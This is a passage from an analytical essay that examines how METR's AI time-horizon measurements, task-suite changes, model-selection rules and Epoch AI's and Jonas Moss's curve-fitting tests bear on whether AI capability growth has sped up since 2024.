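| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 126 | 165 | 115 |
| o3 | 204 | 247 | 137 |

In August 2025, an analyst who measured the trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet could conclude that the speedup was continuing, while one who measured it from o3, released seven weeks later, would find almost exactly the old doubling time of seven months. In the five days before Claude Opus 4.5 was released, measuring up to the newest record-setting model gave a doubling time of 165 or 247 days, depending on the starting model. Claude Opus 4.5 brought the two figures much closer together.

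Slopes calculated from only two models exaggerate this kind of disagreement because an unusually high or low score for either model directly changes the result. A regression spreads the influence over all the models. For example, a regression on the nine record-setting models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 gives a doubling time of about 125 days. Leaving out Claude 3.7 Sonnet changes that by less than a day because it lies close to the line and has little leverage.

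A regression is more sensitive to the choice of models when the period is short. A line fitted to the six record-setting models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, including xAI's Grok 4, has a doubling time of 146 days. Starting with o3 instead gives 164 days, and starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but leaving out Claude Opus 4.5 gives 177. These differences are smaller than those between the two-point slopes, but including Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November, still shortens the doubling time by about a month.

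The horizon estimates are also uncertain. In a January note, one of the paper's main authors warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5's estimate of 289 minutes had a 95% interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed at 56 minutes, the ends of that interval correspond to doubling times of 280 and 61 days. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, since the two models' estimates share part of their error.

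Most of these comparisons depend on a small set of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, a range in which METR's original suite had just 14 tasks. If those tasks were unusually easy for AI compared with shorter ones, progress would seem to speed up as models reached that range.

How METR scores failed runs could also change the rate. A commenter on tdko's running log of METR's results on LessWrong noted that GPT-5's horizon might have been 161 minutes without the failures METR considered spurious. That would shorten the doubling time between o3 and GPT-5 from 204 days to 146. A fair comparison would need the same correction for o3, which might cancel part of the difference.

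In the discussion under tdko's log, opinions shifted quickly with each result. When Claude Opus 4 scored below o3, one reader thought progress looked more consistent with the slower trend from before reasoning models. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below GPT-5, another concluded that the faster trend had not held up. Neither model had set a record, so a fit limited to record-setting models would have excluded both. Claude Opus 4.5 came out within two months of the Sonnet 4.5 result and had more than double GPT-5's horizon.

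The recent speedup is also much harder to see in the 80% horizons. They rose from about 20 minutes for o3 to 25 for GPT-5 and 32 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a doubling time of about 320 days. Claude Opus 4.5, despite the jump in its 50% horizon, had an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. METR later corrected a modelling problem that had slightly lowered the 80% horizons of some recent models. Still, the figures available at the end of 2025 show fast growth since o3 in the length of tasks that models could complete about half the time, but not in the length of those they could complete reliably.

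### A faster trend or a single jump

Reasoning models are a plausible cause of a lasting speedup. Developers train them partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a correct result and can teach it to carry out long sequences of actions. Kwa and colleagues suggested that this training could explain the faster growth in time horizons since 2024. They thought the training would more likely than not keep growth above its 2019–2024 rate. But they also considered that it might give only a one-time boost, with growth slowing once developers had made the easiest improvements.

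If o3 was a single jump, the time horizons of later models should grow from its 94 minutes at roughly the old rate, doubling every 207 days. If the trend had become permanently steeper, they should double about every 114 days, the rate across the seven models from GPT-4o to o3.

| Model | Measured horizon (minutes) | Expected after a single jump | Expected with a steeper trend |
|---|---|---|---|
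| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 109 | 124 | 156 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 | 137 | 186 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 173 | 194 | 350 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 | 197 | 360 |

Until the last week of November, a single jump matched the results better than a steeper trend did. GPT-5's horizon was almost exactly what a single jump predicted, and the other two models were somewhat below that prediction. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to the steeper trend, but its interval easily included both predictions. Both sets of predictions start from o3's measured horizon, so they are too high if that measurement was too high.

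Luck in the timing of a few strong releases could explain part of the apparent speedup. Seven record-setting models came out in the eleven months from May 2024 to April 2025, compared with five in the five years before. When METR measures many similar models within a short time, those with favorable measurement errors are more likely to set records. That could account for steep stretches such as the one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, where the horizon grew by three-quarters of a doubling in 51 days. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the whole period. If o3's high score had been mostly luck, later models should have fallen back toward the original long-run trend line. Instead, GPT-5's horizon was about 1.8 times the value on that line, as o3's had been.

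A single jump of 0.8 doublings, followed by a return to one doubling every 207 days, would bring every later milestone forward by less than six months. A steeper trend, with the doubling time permanently reduced from 207 to 114 days, would cut the remaining time to any milestone by almost half.

METR's account in January 2026 could support either a steady trend or a recent speed-up. METR said the rate measured over 2025 was consistent with historical trends, and its original tasks still gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019. But for models since 2024, growth was roughly twice as fast, both on those tasks and on the larger set introduced that month.

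## The January 2026 re-measurement with fewer models

On January 29, 2026, METR replaced its original task suite, TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Both estimates end with the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, so no new release caused the difference. METR had changed both how it measured progress and which models it measured.

### What METR changed

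METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The additional long tasks made the horizon estimates for the newest models less uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, software it had built, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

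Of the 33 models with a TH1 horizon, METR re-estimated only 14, and the number of record-setting models fell from 17 to 11. METR gives three reasons for leaving models out:

- Some were no longer publicly available.
- Some, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed major changes to the agent software.
- Some had been far from the frontier when they came out, so they were unlikely to change the trend.

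Leaving out the last group does not affect a fit to record-setting models, which excludes them anyway. The other two reasons are unrelated to a model's capability. If a company retires a record-setting model, every later re-measurement may have to leave it out. METR tested the original GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks shortly before they became unavailable, and had to use the old software. The software problem removed the three oldest models, which have the most leverage on the long-run slope.

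### The doubling times before and after

| Models included | TH1 doubling time, days (95% interval) | TH1.1 doubling time, days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All years | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under TH1.1, but that figure is roughly the fall in doubling time. The growth rate rose by 26%, from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8.

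The all-years figure hardly moved because METR had no TH1.1 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reused the old ones. Those three models fix the early end of the trend line and change how much the other models affect its slope. The record-setting models that METR re-measured have an average release date of October 1, 2024, long after both 2023 versions of GPT-4. Adding the three older models moves the average back to early November 2023, within three days of GPT-4 Turbo's release. METR cut GPT-4 Turbo's horizon by more than half, but this hardly affects the slope because the model is so close to the average date.

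Reusing the old horizons is a reasonable shortcut for GPT-2 and GPT-3, because their horizons depend on the 66 short tasks and METR took all its additions from HCAST, its collection of longer software tasks. But the combined line fits slightly worse than the old one. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found a similar problem after merging the two datasets. The models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet put a visible kink in the trend, which a single smooth curve fits poorly. An unchanged average of 196 days is therefore compatible with slower growth early on and faster growth later.

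The since-2024 row deserves less weight than the other two. METR gives no interval for it and doesn't list the models it used. A line fitted to the record-setting models from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, using TH1 horizons and public release dates, has a doubling time of about 130 days, compared with METR's 109. The same method reproduces METR's other two TH1 figures to within a day, so METR probably used a different set of models or dates for the since-2024 row.

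### New horizons or missing models

METR notes that the two since-2023 fits use overlapping but not identical sets of models. It doesn't say how much of the change comes from the new horizons and how much from the missing models, and the independent reanalyses of its data don't include that breakdown either. The published horizons are enough for a rough estimate.

Under TH1, thirteen models from GPT-4 onward had a longer horizon than every earlier model, and a line fitted to them gives METR's doubling time of 165 days. Two of them, Grok 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had no TH1.1 horizon in January. Removing these two and leaving the other horizons unchanged gives 164 days. That leaves eleven models, the same number that METR counts as record-setting under TH1.1. METR's comparison table has new horizons for six of these eleven, and using them shortens the doubling time to 134 days. The other five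 models are from 2024, and their new horizons presumably explain most of the remaining three-day difference from METR's TH1.1 doubling time.

Another check is to fit the trend only to the seven models that have both an old and a new horizon in METR's table, including Claude Opus 4, which set no record. The doubling time falls from 174 days with the old horizons to 138 with the new ones, almost the same proportional change as in METR's own figures. So the re-measurement accounts for nearly all of the faster rate since 2023, and the missing models account for very little.

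| Model | TH1 horizon (minutes) | TH1.1 horizon (minutes) | Change | Days from average date | Share of the change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | −567 | 32% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | −330 | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | +146 | 1% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | +197 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | +310 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | +419 | 6% |

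The first four columns come from METR, and the last two are calculated for the eleven-model fit. METR lowered its time horizon estimates for the two models that came out before the average release date and raised them for the four that came out after it. Both changes make the trend line steeper.

The two GPT-4 versions account for about 69% of the change. Updating only their horizons would give a doubling time of 142 days, while updating only those of the four later models would give 153 days. So TH1.1 shows faster progress since 2023 mainly because its horizons for the 2023 models are shorter, and less because its horizons for the 2025 models are longer.

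METR says the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals, but GPT-4 Turbo's new time horizon of 3.6 minutes is below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. The model counts as a record only because its estimate is slightly higher than GPT-4's 3.5 minutes. If it had been a few seconds lower, the record rule would have excluded GPT-4 Turbo, and the doubling time would have been 140 days instead of 134.

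### Why the horizons moved

METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance differences between runs, and only a small share to the new software. To check the software's effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The difference in scores was statistically significant for GPT-4o and o3. But when METR ran three models on the new tasks with both systems, each model's horizon was nearly the same. The original GPT-4 ran only on the old software, so the new software can't explain its 35% drop.

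METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would give a slightly different trend. It considers the new suite better overall and the change worth accepting.

The new since-2023 doubling time is inside the old confidence interval, but METR warns against being too reassured by this. The interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, yet the doubling time fell by a fifth even though 155 of the 228 tasks were carried over from TH1, some in revised form.

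The faster rate on TH1.1 is therefore weak evidence that progress was faster than the older data suggested, and better evidence that the recent slope depends on which tasks METR uses to measure the models of 2023. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent analysis of the TH1.1 data, finds a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), which agrees with METR's rate. It estimates the difficulty of each task separately, rather than treating all tasks of the same length as equally hard, so METR's curve-fitting method is an unlikely source of the fast rate. The tasks could still be a source, since both analyses use the same ones.

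### The March 2026 correction

On March 3, 2026, METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted the success curves. The software used *regularization*, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fit. It chose each model's horizon h and steepness β to maximize

C × (fit to the data) − β²

with C set to 10. The second term made every curve a little too flat. METR raised C to 100,000, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect.

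According to METR, the mistake tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. A strong model succeeds on most of the suite, so most of its data come from tasks where its success rate is high. If the curve falls too gently from there, it reaches 50% at too long a task. A weak model fails on most of the suite, and a curve that is too flat over those failures crosses 50% at too short a task.

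The fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on February 5, fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

Errors that lower the early models and raise the late ones make the trend too steep, so the correction should lengthen the doubling time. METR's note gives no new figure, but other people recorded METR's fitted values at different times:

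| METR's fit | All years (days) | Since 2023 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, first TH1.1 release | 196.5 | 130.8 |
| February 20, 2026, with Opus 4.6, before the fix | 182.7 | 122.6 |
| After the fix | about 188 | about 129 |

The February values come from akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, a newsletter that tracks AI forecasts. It reports a 43-day fall in the since-2023 doubling time, but measures it from TH1's 165.3 days. The fall from METR's first TH1.1 fit was 8 days. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* gives the corrected values. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the same since-2023 figure, taken from METR's file in October 2026, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

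The rise in doubling time from 123 to 129 days comes only partly from the fix, because METR also added GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview between the two readings. Based on published figures, the fix lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 by about 8%, GPT-5.2 by 10% and Claude Opus 4.6 by 17%. Those three reductions alone would lengthen the February doubling time by roughly three days, about half of the total rise.

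An error of up to 20% in the newest horizons thus changed the trend modestly, and much less than the new tasks did. Such errors will matter more as models approach the limit of what the suite can measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes TH1.1 as nearly saturated. The suite's longest tasks no longer show clearly where the best models begin to fail, so the estimates depend more on the assumed shape of the curve.

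### The "10x per year" reading

The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* treats TH1.1 as confirmation that progress sped up. It puts growth at about 10x per year, up from about 3x before 2024. The 10x figure assumes a doubling time of about 3.5 months, based on doubling times of about 3 months for models from 2025 alone and about 4 months for models from 2024 and 2025.

METR's release gives no separate doubling time for 2025. The closest it gives are 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023, so the post may have placed each trend a year too late. The four record-setting models of 2025 with new horizon estimates, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, have a doubling time of about 120 days, or roughly eightfold growth per year. METR's corrected fit since 2023 implies sevenfold growth per year. Growth was fast by all of these estimates, but tenfold is toward the high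 end.

As a cross-check, the post cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports this, finding that the index's growth accelerated by 90% in April 2024. For METR's time horizons, it finds a later acceleration of 40% in October 2024, well short of the doubling in speed that the post describes.

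#### Why the fast pace might be temporary

*METR Time Horizons* argues that at least one of three things will happen: models will max out METR's and Epoch AI's benchmarks without being close to human-level general intelligence, the fast pace of progress will end in 2026 or 2027, or general intelligence will arrive in the late 2020s. Its best guess is that progress will slow.

The post argues that companies could scale up reinforcement learning quickly because it began as a small share of their training budgets. A company that spends 1% of its budget on this method can spend ten times as much and still use only a tenth of the budget. Once reinforcement learning takes half the budget, another tenfold increase would require far more chips. According to the post, this rapid scaling would probably last not much more than another year. The post also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's view that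 most of the recent gains came from using more computing power when models answer, which would likewise point to a return to the earlier rate.

Even a temporary speedup would leave a lasting gain. After two years at the faster rate, time horizons would be about ten times longer than they would have been at the old rate, which would need another two years to reach the same length. According to the post, companies got this gain without increasing their computing power any faster than before.

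That last point also weakens the case for a slowdown. If one new training method could speed up progress without faster growth in computing power, another might do the same when reinforcement learning can't be scaled up much further. According to the post, better agent software, methods that let models keep learning after training, or AI's own help with research could speed up progress even more.

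#### The replies

One reader pointed to METR's chart of 80% horizons, where progress seemed to stall after GPT-4, speed up while companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and return to the earlier slope after o3. This fits a temporary speedup, but the reader thought it had already ended, whereas the post's author expected it to end in 2026 or 2027. The author found the difference from the 50% chart striking but, since that chart showed no such slowdown, wanted to see more models before calling it a trend.

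Another reply suggested that measurement noise had inflated the newest 50% horizons, and a commenter linked to a METR employee who thought the same about Claude Opus 4.6 and other recent models. The corrected figures collected by Metavert support this. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, eight weeks later, the 50% horizon doubled from 5.9 to 12.0 hours, but the 80% horizon rose only from 66 to 70 minutes. Opus 4.6 might instead have improved mostly on very long tasks. However, its 50% horizon has a 95% interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and a short trend that ends with this model depends heavily on that estimate.

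*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues more broadly that METR's data can show a trend over several years but are too noisy for shorter periods. Its example is that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the post considers Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, obviously more capable. The overlap makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, as it does for o3 and GPT-5. The January re-measurement supports the objection more strongly, because replacing less than a third of the tasks cut the doubling time for the period since 2023 by 35 days.

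*How to game the METR plot* questions whether the trend could have looked different, arguing that METR adds models mainly when it expects them to push the frontier and that, under a logistic curve, each additional task solved will tend to continue the line. This could help explain why the points lie so close to a straight line, but not why the line would become steeper. However, METR does publish results for models that set no record, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored just below GPT-5.2.

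Others thought the fast pace would continue. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR revisits her January forecast that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. She had relied mostly on the long-run trend. If the horizon starts the year at five hours, it ends at about 16 hours with a doubling time of 212 days, 43 hours with 118 days, and 54 hours with the 3.5 months she gives for 2025. After the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, and concluded that she would have done better to extrapolate from the previous year alone.

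Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally either. She gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once in six attempts, and it solved four of those every time. These results are good evidence that the model could do some day-long tasks, whatever its exact horizon. They are much weaker evidence about the doubling time, which also depends on how well METR measured earlier models.

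## Epoch AI's test of four rules for choosing models

Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry wrote *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* for Epoch AI in April 2026. Barry also wrote METR's March note on modelling assumptions. The report tests for a speedup in four measures of AI progress, using four different rules for choosing models. The measures are METR's time horizon, from the TH1.1 data, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

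### Four versions of the same history

For each measure, Denain and Barry prepared these versions of the data:

- **Record-setting models:** one point for each new record.
- **Named releases:** the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.
- **Daily maximum:** one point per day, showing the best score available that day. The line stays flat between records and jumps at each new one.
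- **Daily interpolation:** one point per day, on a straight line drawn from each record to the next.

The last version avoids a problem that Epoch AI describes, in which more frequent releases "mechanically" look like faster progress. Suppose the technology improves at a constant rate of one doubling every six months, and that companies release one model a year for two years and then one every three months. Every model is exactly on the trend when it comes out.

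| Year | Releases (month) | Average daily maximum (doublings) | Average daily interpolation (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 24, 27, 30, 33 | 4.75 | 5 |
| 4 | 36, 39, 42, 45 | 6.75 | 7 |

The daily maximum rises by 2.75 doublings from year 2 to year 3, as if the doubling time had fallen from 6 months to 4.4. The best available model is on average six months out of date with yearly releases but only six weeks out of date with quarterly ones, and the daily maximum catches up by the difference. This happens only once, and by year 4 the rise is back to 2 doublings. The interpolated line rises by 2 doublings every year.

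Record-setting models in METR's series came out more often after GPT-4o. The current record holder was 108 days old on average between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, and about 30 days old on average between GPT-4o and o3 in April 2025. At the long-run trend of one doubling every 207 days, that drop of about 78 days accounts for about 0.4 doublings. The measured horizon doubled 3.4 times between GPT-4o and o3, compared with 1.6 times on the long-run trend, so more frequent releases can't explain most of the 1.8-doubling gap.

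A fit to the record-setting models has a milder version of the problem, because each record counts as one point and a year with many records gets more weight than one with few. Denain and Barry therefore scored their forecasts for the record-setting and named models both per release and per day.

Interpolation has its own drawback, because its value for a day between two records depends on a model that had not yet been released. A forecast starting from that day would therefore use some information from the period it is meant to predict. Starting forecasts only on release days would prevent this, but Epoch AI doesn't say whether it did so.

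### Why record-setters tend to be lucky

The record rule also favors models that score too high by chance, and drawing lines between the records doesn't remove this bias. Suppose several models all have a true horizon of 60 minutes, and a test is equally likely to give 40, 60 or 90 minutes for each. If an evaluator tests one model, the result is right on average (on a logarithmic scale). If it tests six, there is a 91% chance that at least one scores 90 and becomes the record. The chart then shows more than half a doubling of progress, even though the true horizon hasn't changed.

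If every record were too high by the same factor, the slope would not change. It does change if evaluators test more models in later years, because each extra model is another chance at a lucky score. Epoch AI's copy of METR's original estimates lists 3 models released in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 17 in 2025. Many of the later models were far below the frontier and had little chance of setting a record by luck, so the real bias is probably smaller than the half doubling in the example.

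METR applied similar reasoning to tasks in a March note. Estimates of how long a task takes people are noisy, so the tasks that appear longest are mostly ones whose times were overestimated. This especially inflates the horizons of the most capable models. One rough correction lowers them by about 30%, although METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A 30% cut at the end of the series is half a doubling, and it would make recent growth look slower under any rule for choosing models.

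Choosing models by name avoids the first bias, since a lucky score doesn't help a model qualify. But some of the chosen models may be well behind the frontier. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had a horizon of 39 minutes on METR's original tasks in June 2025, two months after o3 had reached 94 minutes. Someone also has to decide what counts as a minor variant.

Denain and Barry report that their main conclusions hold in all four versions. This is good evidence that neither release frequency nor lucky records produced the speedup. But the first version and both daily versions are built from the same record-setting models, and only the version using named releases has a different list, so the four results are not fully independent.

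### Eight curves and a forecasting test

Epoch AI's earlier analysis of the speedup compared a straight line with a bent one and left smoothly accelerating growth for later work. The April report compares eight curves. In their formulas, y is the score and t is the number of years since the first model in the series.

| Curve | Formula | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
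| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | One rate for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Bent line | y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − k), or a straight line | Changes once, at date k, if at all |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t), c ≥ 0 | Speeds up, but more and more gently |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct², c ≥ 0 | Speeds up steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | Speeds up, at a pace set by p |
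| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct), c > 0 | Speeds up in proportion to the growth so far |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

For METR's data, y is the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means that the horizon grows exponentially, and the "exponential" curve means that it grows much faster than that. When scores are rising, the last five curves can only bend upward. Only the split and the bent line could have shown a slowdown, and none of the eight curves levels off.

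A flexible curve will usually fit past data better than a straight line, so Denain and Barry judged the curves by their forecasts instead. They fitted each curve to the models up to a certain date, predicted the later ones and recorded the errors. They then added one more observation to the fit and repeated the process, a method called *expanding-window cross-validation*. Their forecasts ranged from the next model only to a year ahead, and they had decided beforehand to treat the six-month forecast as the main one.

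In METR's series, for example, the starting window for the first step ends in January 2024. A straight line fitted to METR's original horizons for the five record-setting models up to then, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 Turbo, predicts 14 minutes for GPT-4o and 16 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two models that set records in the next six months. METR measured 9 and 19 minutes. The root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) is a little under half a doubling. The winning curve has the lowest average error over all the windows.

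This example needs the three models from before 2023, and the real test probably did too. Denain and Barry say the straight line in their summary was fitted to data from 2023 onward. But they also say they chose the starting windows to give each curve at least four or five points, and METR has only two record-setting models from 2023. Whether the test included the earlier models matters because GPT-2 and GPT-3 have far more leverage than any later model, as they do in METR's own fits.

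Finally, Epoch AI checked how easily the winning curve could change. For the versions with one point per model, they dropped each observation in turn. For the daily versions, they dropped blocks of consecutive days covering 10% of the series, because removing a single day from a nearly continuous line would have no effect. They also counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials as "best-performing".

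With fewer than 20 models, a single deletion is enough to pass the 5% threshold and bring in a rival. This makes it easy for runners-up to qualify, which suits the test's purpose. Epoch AI calls the technique approximate rather than formal. Dropping models one at a time still misses pairs that hide each other's influence, as GPT-2 and GPT-3 do in the long-run trend.

### Three measures speed up and one does not

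On three of the four measures, including METR's time horizon, the straight line did clearly worse than curves that allow a speedup. The split did best across the three, with reasoning models starting with a one-time jump in performance and then improving two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Denain and Barry conclude that growth sped up but that the data can't determine its current rate.

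All three measures focus on programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in both, which makes them natural targets for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose quality is harder to check.

On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their recent training on conditions like these. That could explain the steady pace. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in pace.

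In *WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026), the benchmark's creator converted its results into time horizons and found a doubling time of 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8) from June 2023 to February 2026. The author saw no bend in the trend in 2024 but gave this little weight, since only a few of the ten models are older than that. The task lengths are also guesses by four language models. For the three tasks the author also estimated, the models' guesses were three to eight times longer than the author's.

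The individual horizons look more like a jump than a lasting speedup. They doubled about every five months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then more than tripled in the three months to o1-preview. From o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.6, they doubled about every six and a half months. A straight line can pass close to all the points because the jump offsets the slower growth after it. However, GPT-4's horizon has an interval from 4 to 51 minutes, so the five-month doubling time is very uncertain.

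### Sorting models into two groups

The split curve requires deciding which models are reasoning models, a selection choice like the others. Denain and Barry acknowledge that the groups aren't cleanly separated. Over the same few months, companies began training models to reason at length, used more reinforcement learning and used more computing power for each answer.

In a September 2026 follow-up that covers only the Capabilities Index, Epoch AI gives an exact rule for sorting reasoning from non-reasoning models. Every model released up to GPT-4.5, in February 2025, counts as non-reasoning except for seven listed models, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every later model counts as reasoning. The two groups overlap for only five and a half months, so the rule largely separates older models from newer ones.

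The follow-up fits a line to the record-setting models within each group and finds growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The slower rate depends heavily on GPT-4, the first of the ten models in the non-reasoning fit, which came out almost a year before the second. GPT-4's leverage is 0.68, higher than GPT-2's in METR's long-run fit. Refitting the published scores without GPT-4 raises the non-reasoning rate from 6.4 points a year to 10.8. Reasoning models then improve 1.3 times as fast as the others, instead of 2.2 times.

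GPT-4's score is also uncertain. The March 2023 version scored 126.2 points, but the June 2023 version scored 121.9. The two versions may differ in ability, or the March score may be high by chance. The record rule keeps the March score in either case. Replacing it with the June score would raise the non-reasoning rate to 8.3 points a year. The April report was less sensitive to this uncertainty because it extended the index back to GPT-3.5, which gave it another early model.

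METR's data allow a similar check on how the models are sorted into groups. In the discussion under *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one reader noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been so good at software engineering that people suspected it was trained with reinforcement learning. Both versions of it kept up well with o1 on such tasks. If reinforcement learning distinguishes the faster group, both versions might belong there. The table shows the effect of moving them, using METR's original horizons for record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.5.

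| First model | Group of the two Claude 3.5 Sonnets | Non-reasoning doubling time (days) | Reasoning doubling time (days) | Ratio of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Non-reasoning | 219 | 137 | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 | Reasoning | 229 | 140 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4 | Non-reasoning | 259 | 137 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4 | Reasoning | 542 | 140 | 3.9 |

The rate for reasoning models hardly changes, but the slower rate they are compared with does, especially in a series that starts with GPT-4, where moving the two Sonnets leaves only three models on the non-reasoning line. The figure of "two to three times faster" is therefore uncertain mostly because nobody knows exactly how fast the older models were improving.

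#### A bend before the first reasoning model

The date of the speedup is another difficulty, because it appears to come before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In the random-deletion test in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, half of the best-fitting bends fell between late February and early May 2024, and about 95% came before mid-May. Epoch AI's earlier analysis of the Capabilities Index put the bend in April 2024, with a 90% interval that ended in August.

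These dates are weaker evidence against the split than they seem. Both analyses required the two halves of the bent line to meet. If reasoning models began with a jump and then improved faster, their trend line, extended backward, would meet the older line before the first of them came out. In the September follow-up, the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the older one at o1-preview's release and rises 7.8 points a year faster. The lines therefore cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model was released.

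The stronger objection is that progress in non-reasoning models seems to have sped up too. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, their best score on the index rose by 11 points, nearly twice the 6 points a year shown by the line fitted to them. The evidence for faster growth since 2024 is therefore better than the evidence that reasoning models alone caused it. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* nevertheless leaned toward reasoning as the cause, because the alternatives seemed less likely. The post later added a plot that had separate lines for the two groups and included models that had set no record, and said this looked like good evidence for that explanation.

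The forecasting test can't settle the matter, because it gives the split information that no real forecaster would have had. METR's first window ends eight months before o1-preview was released. Nobody fitting a trend then could have known that a second group of models was coming, or which models to put in it. Epoch AI also doesn't explain how the split predicts reasoning models from windows that contain none. The smooth curves and the bent line don't require sorting models into groups, so the fact that they beat the straight line is better evidence of a speedup.

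### Four curves that fit equally well

Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) reached a more cautious conclusion two months before Epoch AI's report. Moss fitted the TH1.1 results with a Bayesian model that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability. He tried four paths for ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four predicted left-out results almost equally well.

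The three curves gave different forecasts. On average, the straight line reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 and the quadratic reached it in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, which Moss uses as a possible threshold for fully automated coding, the average dates were July 2032 with the straight line and December 2029 with the quadratic. The curve that levels off almost never reached one month.

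Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the group has data back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of these curves would fit the early years badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older models, the scores of the four curves ended up, if anything, closer together. On this measure, adding the older models did not rule out any of the curves, even though those models put a kink in the trend.

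However, that measure is probably not very sensitive to the shape of the trend. Moss's model lets each AI deviate from the trend, so it can predict a left-out result mostly from the same AI's results on other tasks. Epoch AI's test leaves out later models entirely, so their results can be predicted only from the trend. This makes it the better test of whether growth has changed, although it uses far fewer data points.

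The two analyses also agree more than their titles suggest. Both find that several accelerating curves fit about equally well, and neither shows which is right. They differ on the straight line, which Epoch AI could reject but Moss couldn't. Moss wanted to try a line with a bend around the release of o1, which he thought looked better on METR's original chart, but he left it out. Epoch AI's report includes both a bent line and the split.

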